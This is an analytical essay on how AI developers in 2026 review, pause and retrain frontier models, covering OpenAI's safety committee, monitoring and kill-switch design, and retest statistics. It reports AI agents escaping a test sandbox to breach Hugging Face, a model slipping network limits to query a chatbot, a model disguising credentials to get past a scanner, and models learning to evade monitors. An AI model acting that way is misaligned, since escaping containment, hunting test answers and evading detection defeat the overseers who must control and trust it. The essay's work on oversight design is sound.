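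Warnings from lower-level employees have to pass through even more layers of management to reach the committee. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees reportedly told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who were citing *The New York Times*, so it is a third-hand account of a private conversation. It still describes a common problem, which is that an executive who has just rejected a warning has little reason to repeat it to the committee that could overrule him.

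Information can also be accurate and complete but arrive too late. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, reports suggested that the model used "recurrent depth", which moves some of a model's reasoning from readable text into internal calculations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called it "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date", Rediff reported. He had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and said the investigators had relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the concern came from "confused reporting" and that the change was more limited than some reports implied.

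Whoever is right about Astra, engineers settle a model's basic design before they train it. A committee that learns of the design a few weeks before launch can only accept the model or reject the product of an enormous investment, and most committees would hesitate to reject it over a disputed technical point. If the committee learns of the design before training, it can ask for a change at a fraction of the cost.

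### When the reviewed can remove the reviewers

The hardest test of a veto is whether its holders keep their positions after using it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used a stronger power than a veto when they dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with them. Staff protested, Microsoft intervened, and Altman was chief executive again within days. McCauley and another independent director resigned. Piedmont Exedra reported Campbell's concern that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

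OpenAI's directors acted within their legal powers when they dismissed the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its employees and its main investor. Anyone who now sits on a safety committee there knows this history. However, halting one model for a few weeks would affect staff and investors much less than losing the chief executive, so a narrow veto may hold even though the dismissal did not.

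Members of the current Safety and Security Committee have some protection against investors. Shareholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring took effect. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74). That percentage will fall if the nonprofit's stake shrinks. A director removed from the company's board could still remain on the Foundation's board and on the committee.

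Employees who do the risk assessments are far less secure. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its preparedness team in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role the following spring. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time, according to Obsolete. Candela cheerfully described his move as a return to hands-on work, so it would be wrong to treat it as a punishment. A former senior employee was more worried about Mądry's case and told Obsolete that, for a time, nobody else in a safety role at OpenAI had any real power.

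OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 raises the same worry about the staff who supply evidence. The company said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Constantin reported that the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

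Nobody has established that OpenAI fired the three employees for trying to hold back a model. But the effect on review depends less on the company's actual motive than on what other employees believe it was. Testers who think that discussing a weak monitor with an outsider could end their careers may still report accurate test results but stop giving informal warnings.

### Google's Bard and a disputed override

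Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, under pressure from the success of ChatGPT. The following month, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team. They had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm.

Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited experimental launch with additional protections. The two versions differ on who made the decision and whether anyone softened the reviewers' conclusion before it reached senior leaders, but in both, the reviewers raised serious objections and Google went ahead with the launch.

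Google's reviewers had no veto over Bard's release. They could only advise, and senior leaders were free to weigh the risk of harm against the risk of falling behind OpenAI. The leaders may have been right, since finding that a product "could cause harm" doesn't establish that the harm would outweigh the benefits. But the public learned of the disagreement only because employees talked to a reporter, and then had to choose between two accounts of it. If Google had published the recommendation and its reasons for rejecting it, outsiders could have judged the decision on its merits.

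The effect of a missing approval can also differ between companies. Under OpenAI's rule against filibusters, a release can go ahead while an advisory group is still waiting for a test result. The company has a legitimate reason for this rule, because otherwise a few reluctant advisers could block a model indefinitely without defending their position. A deadline would also prevent this. Heron's committee might have ten working days to decide, and if it missed the deadline, the full board would take up the question. Heron would stay unreleased in the meantime.

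### Who held back the models of 2026

OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described the pause as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development for security reasons.

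OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights and extra monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before its release.

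Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. The framework's April 2025 wording was stronger, requiring OpenAI to *halt* further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level.

OpenAI can argue that the rule did not yet apply in August, because it covered models that had reached the threshold and the company had only a preliminary finding. By the time OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, it had spent several weeks building stronger protections, and it can argue that a halt has served its purpose once a company has specified adequate safeguards. A critic could answer that the rule was meant for the period when OpenAI might have a Critical model but lacked a standard for protecting it. If the halt begins only after the company is certain, it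 can keep working while it writes the standard and never have to stop.

The rule's wording favours OpenAI, although its purpose favours the critic. In either case, people inside OpenAI judged when the model had become Critical, what would count as adequate protection and when work could resume, so the rule constrained them only as far as they were willing to apply it.

The older framework set a firmer limit on releases. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* said the company could deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below. A model that scored "critical" without safeguards would have needed safeguards that lowered its score by two levels before release. The test in the 2025 version is whether the safeguards are sufficient. The older limit was less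 rigid than it looks, because the two versions define their levels differently and scoring a model after safeguards also took judgement. But executives who wanted to exceed it would have had to defend a specific score. Axios noted in August that most of the framework still dated from 2023, when Critical models were hypothetical.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release by several weeks to build and test protections, Rediff reported, after the model found two previously unknown software flaws in an internal evaluation. For a time, only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI held back this most advanced version even though, according to Fortune (2026), it regarded sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

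OpenAI warned that the safeguards on the version for everyone else might mistake ordinary activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user might have to review the flagged action. If software was using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop. OpenAI's willingness to accept these interruptions suggests that it did not ignore its reviewers entirely, but management could also have accepted them on its own initiative, for fear of another incident like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave that attack as one of the two developments behind its changes.

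#### A model that went beyond its instructions

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up at the first obstacle, and persistence, which may lead it to work around a restriction it should respect. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

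OpenAI's delay of a new model is the clearest public case of the company withholding a finished model after staff raised concerns. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The criterion was the model's behaviour, so OpenAI did not need to find that the model had reached a new level of dangerous ability. Both Beaumont and CBS News presented the decision as the company's, and neither mentioned the Safety and Security Committee.

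The timing makes this case a weak test of the reviewers' independence. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been commercially and politically reckless, whatever the reviewers advised. A better test of whether they could prevail alone would be a case in which they stopped a launch that management had strong reasons to want.

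#### Limits and delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic has also limited access to some of its strongest models instead of blocking them completely. It released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026, and later restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, as Rediff reported. Limited access is a compromise between people who want a launch and people who fear one, but it makes "veto over release" ambiguous. If a committee can block general release but not access for fifty partners, an executive can start with those partners and add more.

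In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly cited safety and security concerns in discussing the company's delay of a Muse model. Anthropic's chief executive likewise explained that company's pauses in November. Zuckerberg's remarks don't establish whether management chose the delay or reviewers forced it, because he could have presented a forced delay as his own decision.

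| Model | What the company held back | Stated reason | Who publicly took responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** (August and September 2026) | Some development work, parts of the release, full cyber capabilities | Possible, later confirmed, Critical cyber capability | OpenAI's management |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** (September 2026) | The release | Exceeding its scope and authorisation; how it reported its work | OpenAI's management, after its researchers raised concerns |
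| **Claude Mythos Preview** (2026) | General access | Powerful cyber capabilities | Anthropic's management |
| **Muse** (2026) | The release, for a time | Safety and security | Meta's chief executive |

### Has OpenAI's committee used its power?

Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request that the company delay a release until it had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He has since testified that it formally requested two delays.

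That testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. Kolter used the word "request," although the agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee require safeguards and halt a release. A request from someone who can give an order may have the same effect as an order, but if management agrees to it, nobody learns whether the committee would have insisted. A request that Altman refused would test that, but there is no public record of one.

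The veto may have little effect in practice. In 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain warned that a committee without its own staff could become a "rubber stamp". It also feared that a financial incentive could bias the committee towards speed, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation will receive additional shares in OpenAI if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The committee's members are supposed to protect the Foundation's mission, but a long delay could reduce the Foundation's money for pursuing it.

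The reply is that a veto can work without anyone using it, because management anticipates it. Suppose repairing Heron's filter takes three weeks. If the chief executive submits Heron unrepaired and the committee approves, he saves those three weeks. If it refuses, he has to repair the filter anyway, and then wait five more weeks for a second review. Let *p* be the chance of refusal. On average, submitting the unrepaired model saves him

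3(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 3 − 8*p* weeks.

Submitting the faulty model saves time on average only if *p*, the chance of refusal, is below 37.5%. If he thinks refusal is more likely than that, he repairs the filter first, the committee approves Heron, and no veto is recorded. No veto is recorded either if he thinks the committee never refuses anything, because he submits the faulty model and the committee approves it. Refusals appear only when he puts the chance of refusal between zero and 37.5%. At 20%, for example, he would submit the faulty model because doing so saves 1.4 weeks on average, and the committee would refuse it one time in five.

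So an outsider can't tell from the number of vetoes whether a committee is feared or weak. They would also need to know what condition models are in when they reach it, such as whether Heron's filter worked on arrival and whether staff had repaired it because they expected the committee to ask. At OpenAI, a dated record of what the committee saw, what it asked for and what changed would help answer this. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require such records to be written when important decisions are made. The attorneys general could then also check whether the committee had let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, a decision they have the power to challenge.

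The two delays that Kolter described make it hard to claim that the committee never objects. They don't establish that management fears the committee enough to fix problems in advance. That claim needs separate evidence, because management might have made the same good decisions without the threat of a veto.

### The case for and against an executive override

Below the committee, OpenAI's framework leaves Altman free to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices* (2025) makes this one of its main criticisms. The paper examines which actions the framework's wording requires, encourages, allows or prohibits. It finds that the framework calls for evaluating only a small minority of the risks researchers have catalogued, and allows the chief executive to deploy even very dangerous systems.

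This is persuasive as a reading of the framework alone. If one person may accept any remaining risk, the safeguards listed earlier in the document are recommendations to that person. However, the paper appeared before the October 2025 restructuring, and the committee's power to halt a release now also rests on agreements with two attorneys general, who can enforce them. Altman's advisers cannot reverse his override, but the committee can if it learns of the disagreement in time.

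There is a serious argument for giving executives the decision. A safety group sees the harm a release could cause more clearly than the good it could do. If Astra finds flaws in widely used software, for example, withholding Astra from defenders leaves those flaws open for attackers to discover. People are also more likely to blame reviewers for approving a model that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one by six months. An executive has to answer for both kinds of mistake. When one named person decides, everybody knows whom to hold responsible, whereas committee members can blame each other.

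But executives also have lopsided incentives, because the company gains the revenue from an early launch while strangers may bear most of the harm. Knowing who is responsible also does little good if nobody can impose consequences. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but within a week he was back and two of them had gone. This is a counterexample to the assumption, common among defenders of executive authority, that a board can dismiss the chief executive when necessary.

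The accountability argument also allows for a veto in the worst cases. Executives could decide how to balance usefulness against ordinary risks, for example when a safeguard interrupts too many harmless tasks. A separate body could decide whether the chance of mass casualties was low enough to proceed. Management would mostly handle the trade-off that Jain described, while the separate body would rule on a Critical cyber capability. That body would also need the right to decide borderline cases, because otherwise executives would classify them as ordinary.

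If Altman can still override his advisers, OpenAI's directors should at least know about any override before the launch. They can currently discover a rejected recommendation from the company's internal records only afterwards. If OpenAI had to send any rejected recommendation to Kolter's committee, with Altman's written reasons, several days before releasing the model, Altman would keep his authority over his advisers and the committee would learn of the disagreement in time to use its own authority.

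## Criteria for pausing training and for retraining a model

A committee that learned of every override before a launch would still have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had removed the guardrails from both. The agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, whose site also held the answers to the test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

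The testing that a framework requires before release can therefore cause harm. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. Aircraft makers also need permission for test flights. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar requirement for training and testing.

OpenAI already required safeguards during development at the Critical level, but it announced only in August, after the attack, that Astra might have reached that level.

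### Permission to train

In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases that cover much of what could go wrong in a reinforcement learning run. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, staff review the training tasks and graders, analyse earlier runs, measure the model's alignment, describe how they will contain and monitor it, and state which risks remain. Colleagues add dissents as "pre-mortems", in which they suppose that the run has gone badly and explain why.

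The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist then approve the run. If all three have to sign, the Head of Safety has a veto over training, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations about a release. thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. This seems sensible, because the research lead presumably wants the run to go ahead and all three work for the same chief executive.

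A well-written argument can persuade three busy people, so OpenAI also wants developers to set fixed limits that block a run, such as a limit on how often a model recognises a test. Heron's developer might set that limit at 20% of tests. If the model recognised 25%, the run would stop even if the research lead had a plausible explanation. OpenAI lets developers choose the number, so a developer with a deadline could set a lenient limit.

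In the later safety reviews, before internal deployment and before release, OpenAI examines the safeguards as well as the model, because a model that is safe enough in a sealed sandbox may not be safe enough with access to the company's code.

### Alerts that stop a run

Heron's safety case might assume that the model can't reach the internet. If that proves false during the run, somebody has to notice and stop the run. OpenAI's monitoring works in layers, according to Business Today. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

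In August, OpenAI set time limits for raising and reviewing alerts. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, Help Net Security reported. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

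OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have given staff more than 30 hours to intervene before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this attack, so the replay is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

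A different case arose on 20 September. A research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's files for the answer. When that failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

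Monitoring detected this attempt and raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as planned. Staff were unsure whether it should have, and they took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. If the August rule applied, that was about two hours too long.

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes further failures from OpenAI's incident report. In some other cases, the monitor had concluded that a model hadn't reached the internet, on the grounds that the model hadn't learned anything useful there. OpenAI also had a separate detector for unusual network traffic, but had configured it to ignore the environment used for this run.

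thezvi suggests that OpenAI should count an attempt as an incident even if the safeguards block it. On 20 September this could have given staff an earlier warning, since the model had tried to contact search engines and a chatbot directly before it found the gap. It would also produce many more alarms, including some for harmless mistakes, and staff who receive too many alarms start to ignore them.

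To fix the failed stop, OpenAI moved the off switch from the individual research jobs to a central system. As OpenAI's *Control Room* describes, the software running a model needs permission from this system before it produces an answer, and the system denies it once someone has stopped the job. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

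If Control Room fails, the models stop, so an attacker who disabled it would halt the research rather than free it from control. The monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person. But when it leaves the decision to staff, they could spend two hours discussing it.

### What ended each pause

Many developers' policies include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, which METR lists as a common element of these policies. Such commitments don't necessarily specify when development can resume. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of what a developer wants to see before it restarts.

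| What OpenAI paused | When | What it wanted before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of its model for very long tasks | Before 20 July, when it reported that limited access had resumed | Safeguards that caught more unwanted actions in replayed sessions |
| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | An upgraded environment for each job |
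| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger research environments, attacks on them to find weaknesses, and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days after 20 September | A closed network gap and further attacks on the safeguards |

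After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restarted work in stages. It restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI had moved and upgraded it. This approach lets a company resume its safest work early, but requires someone to decide which work is safest.

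OpenAI kept its largest run paused until it had evidence from smaller ones. This order was sensible because a smaller run can reveal a bad grader before a larger model learns from it. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The restart shows that OpenAI was satisfied with the evidence, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence was. A small run could also miss a fault that appears only in more capable models.

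IT之家 reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. The Insider dates the restart to 1 October, so the 11 days appear to be counted from the incident. OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

Before the restart, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the model's access. That is good evidence that it closed this gap. The condition for unknown gaps was vaguer. The pause would last until OpenAI had "performed additional red-teaming", meaning that people or models had attacked the safeguards to find weaknesses. On a literal reading, OpenAI could meet this condition by carrying out the attacks, whatever they found.

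Heron's developer could set a stricter condition and restart only if its strongest model fails to reach the internet in 500 independent attempts and staff stop the run within a minute in each of 20 unannounced drills. The drills would test the step that failed in September. If all 500 attempts failed, the chance of escape would be below about 0.6% per attempt, with 95% confidence (three divided by the number of attempts). That may still be too high for a run with thousands of agents, but outsiders would know what risk the developer had accepted.

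Someone also has to judge whether a developer has met its conditions. In August, OpenAI was still working on clearer rules for "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", according to its account of the Hugging Face attack, which Zinner quotes. Zinner contrasts the views of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and the journalist Ezra Klein. Huang regards containment failures as engineering problems that a company solves by finding the cause, fixing it and improving its process. Klein argues that companies should have to demonstrate that self-improving AI is safe before they pursue it.

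Huang welcomes outside auditors, so the disagreement is partly about when they see the evidence. Auditors must see it before a restart to object while the run is still paused; two months later, they can only report that the company took a risk. OpenAI's November agreements let outside assessors examine training records and checkpoints but do not give them a say in whether a run resumes.

### Anthropic's conditions for delay

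Anthropic wrote at the end of August 2026 that it had also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools in which a model practises. Pausing only the riskier environments lets a company keep training in the others, but it may misjudge which ones are risky. OpenAI's September incident began with a seemingly harmless question about who wrote a blog post.

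In version 3.4 of its written policy, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

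Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company could therefore resume training because a rival had caught up, even if its own model was no safer. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. InfoCom reported a similar concern from OpenAI, which said that its own pause had weakened its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

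This argument has some merit, but a restart condition that depends on rivals barely helps engineers decide what to repair. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances, and its delay to pre-training in November appears to be such a case. The policy lets the company decide when to end a voluntary pause.

Anthropic has also changed its rule on when to reassess models. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after effective compute had grown fourfold or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. If Heron's developer had doubled both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods since the last assessment, the next one would be due, even in the middle of a training run.

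Version 3.4 has no such trigger. Risk Reports follow a schedule, and the additional analyses cover models Anthropic has already deployed. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, but the policy doesn't specify when a model must be reassessed during training. After the Hugging Face attack, this looks like a weakness, because a model can become dangerous before it is first deployed.

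### What to do with a model that fails

Suppose Heron exceeds its authorisation too often to pass. Its developer can add safeguards, limit access, train the model further, return to an earlier version or abandon it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published no rule for choosing among these remedies. OpenAI's September guidelines call for the ability to roll back a model but give no criterion for doing so. Anthropic leaves "any downstream deployment or development plans" to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

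Safeguards are often the fastest remedy. If Heron sometimes tries to change another team's code, the developer can remove its permission to do so the same day. But this doesn't change the model, so the problem returns if Heron finds a way around the restriction or someone steals the model and runs it without the restriction.

Limiting access works best when the danger depends on who uses the model. Vetted defenders, for example, are less likely than anonymous users to use Heron to attack a power grid. Limiting access helps much less when a model exceeds its instructions, because Heron could do that just as easily with a trustworthy user.

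Further training can correct the fault itself and preserves most of the work already done. It is most promising when engineers understand the cause. For example, OpenAI's model for very long tasks stayed aligned for longer after the company trained it to retain instructions.

The monitor that OpenAI added at the same time can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This keeps a false alarm from ending useful work, but a user who badly wants the result may be too willing to continue. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, although the access was limited. The replay it had used to justify the restart was imperfect because it couldn't exactly reconstruct the original conditions, and the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same actions again.

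If engineers know roughly when a fault appeared, they can return to an earlier version of the model. Suppose Heron's checkpoint from week six exceeds its authorisation in 0.05% of runs and the one from week eight does so in 0.3%. The developer can go back to week six, repair the grader and repeat two weeks of training. If it keeps the old grader, it should expect the fault to return. OpenAI took a similar approach after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, it hopes to put the same base model through new reinforcement learning.

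OpenAI decided not to resume training the model in the September incident, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". Engineers can usually hope to fix bad behaviour by finding the grader that rewarded it. Here the grader already penalised the behaviour and the model still looked for a way out, so more training with the same grader would have offered little reassurance. A new run costs far more, but it doesn't start with whatever the old model had learned.

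The choice between training a model further and returning to an earlier version should depend heavily on whether engineers can explain the fault. If they can reproduce it and show what caused it, further training is reasonable. If it stops appearing after a few changes and they don't know why, they can't tell whether they have removed it or made it harder to see, so returning to an earlier version is safer. A developer could publish this rule without revealing anything about its models.

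### Passing by luck and passing by practice

A developer that retrains a failed model will test it again, perhaps many times. Suppose an unfit model has a 5% chance of passing each independent test. Over ten tests, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A strict test therefore becomes quite lenient if the developer allows ten attempts and releases the model after its first pass. The same problem arises if engineers test ten unfit checkpoints and keep whichever one passes.

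The simplest protection is to limit the number of retries and make each test stricter. To keep an unfit model's overall chance of passing at 5% across ten attempts, its chance of passing each one must be about 0.5%. If the requirement is that Heron exceeds its authorisation in fewer than one run in 1,000, each attempt then needs about 5,300 runs without a violation, instead of 3,000.

Alternatively, the developer could make the standard stricter with every retry. It could allow an unfit model a 2.5% chance of passing the first test, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous chance on each test after that. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. Heron would need about 3,700 clean runs on the first test, and each retry would require about 700 more than the test before it. Engineers could always try again, but they would have a reason to repair the fault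 properly first.

These figures assume that engineers haven't trained Heron to pass the test. Suppose it exceeds its authorisation in 30 of 1,000 test tasks, and engineers train it on those tasks until it passes them all. They then test it on 1,000 new tasks, and it fails 24. Its real failure rate has fallen from 3% to about 2.4%, but the original test now shows a rate of 0%.

A held-out test reveals the difference. Engineers can study and train on one set of tasks, while a separate team keeps another set secret and uses it only for the decision. The secret set gradually becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the testers explain which tasks Heron failed, engineers can train for those. Even if the testers report only a "fail", engineers learn that their last change wasn't enough, and after many rounds they may arrive at a model that happens to suit the secret tasks. The final decision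 should therefore be based on fresh tasks, which testers write or select after training has ended.

Developers also have to keep the tasks out of the model's reach, because a model can sometimes get to a test that is absent from its training data. In 2026, OpenAI's models repeatedly looked for answers. The agents in July broke into the company whose site held the answers to their test. The model in September thought it had recognised a benchmark and searched that benchmark's files, which it found in the offline copy of the web that OpenAI had given it. The model for very long tasks tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran the evaluation, and when a scanner blocked it, it disguised its login credential to get past.

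OpenAI's experience gives mixed evidence on whether training against known failures works. OpenAI found that its model for very long tasks behaved more safely in actual use when it improved on tests built from real incidents. This suggests that a model can learn more from realistic tests than how to pass them, although OpenAI published no figures for the improvement. The September model, by contrast, got around its internet restrictions despite training that penalised such behaviour. Two models from one company don't establish how often either result occurs.

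Training against a monitor is riskier than training against an ordinary test, because the developer will still rely on the monitor afterwards. If training penalises Heron whenever the monitor flags its behaviour, Heron can earn the same reward by behaving well or by avoiding detection. OpenAI's advice to hide a model's reasoning from its graders, which The Indian Express reported, is meant to prevent models from learning to avoid detection.

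A developer can also use one monitor in training and keep a second out of it entirely. Suppose each monitor initially flags 50 of every 1,000 runs. If the training monitor flags 2 after training and the held-out monitor flags 40, Heron has probably learned more about avoiding the training monitor's flags than about behaving well. If both fall to 2, the improvement is more likely to be real, unless the monitors are so similar that the same trick works on both.

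thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims Apollo Research will test in its assessment at OpenAI, including that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their controls. Apollo will also see records of how OpenAI intervened during training. If a fault appeared early and then disappeared from the test results, Apollo can use these records to try to find out whether OpenAI corrected it or the model learned to hide it.

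## Whether measurable criteria speed up or slow down engineering

An engineer on Heron could fairly complain that measurable criteria slow everyone down, because secret test tasks, a spare monitor and a tougher pass mark for every retry take work. A colleague could answer that without the criteria, nobody knows what to build. People who argue about this often confuse how clear the criteria are with how strict they are and how long the review takes.

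A criterion is clear if two people who apply it to the same evidence get the same answer. It is strict if meeting it takes a lot of extra work on the model. "The filter must block half of 2,000 reworded requests" is clear and very lenient. "The filter must be robust" is vague, and a strict reviewer could make it very hard to meet. Under either criterion, the reviewer could take an afternoon or two months to reply.

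Medical device reviews can take a long time for reasons unrelated to the standard a device must meet. Manufacturers in the European Union have waited a median of about 19 to 22 months for a certificate, and a substantial part of that time went to steps before the review and to issuing the certificate, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. These figures come from a voluntary industry survey, and some are inconsistent. Still, a regulator that shortened those steps would save time without making any criterion clearer or easier to meet.

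The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eased its rules for some established types of medical device and left others unchanged. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared the two groups and found that deregulation led to more and better new technologies, especially from smaller and less experienced firms. This is a good reason to think that strict approval rules hold back innovation, but it isn't an argument against measurable rules, which can be loosened and remain measurable. Heron's developer, for example, could lower its pass mark from 99% to 95%.

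### How a clear target can save work

Engineers who know that Heron's filter must block 99% of reworded requests can test it every week on requests of their own. If it blocks only 94% in January, they have until mid-February to improve it. Without a numerical target, they may not learn that the filter is inadequate until the reviewers reject it.

OpenAI already gathers early evidence of this kind. According to its *How we measure alignment*, it tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses the results in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. An earlier limit on unauthorised behaviour could have saved some of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra, which was finished but then delayed, but only if the fault was visible before training ended.

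Testing early helps less if the engineers' tests differ from the reviewers'. The team may tune the filter to its own test requests, expect to pass the review and then fail it. Reviewers can reduce this problem by publishing sample tasks that resemble the secret ones.

Clear criteria can also shorten arguments. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company keeps its online services running, describes a standing conflict between product developers, whom Google judges largely on speed, and reliability engineers, whom it judges on reliability. Each group also knows things the other doesn't. Such teams usually compromise informally, but nobody can show that the result reflects more than the "negotiating skills of the engineers involved". An agreed measure gives them another basis for deciding.

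With a measurable criterion, people who would have argued about Heron's safety will argue instead about the 99% threshold, or about whether a half-answered request counts as blocked. But they can have that argument once, before anyone knows which release it will delay, rather than every time a team wants to launch.

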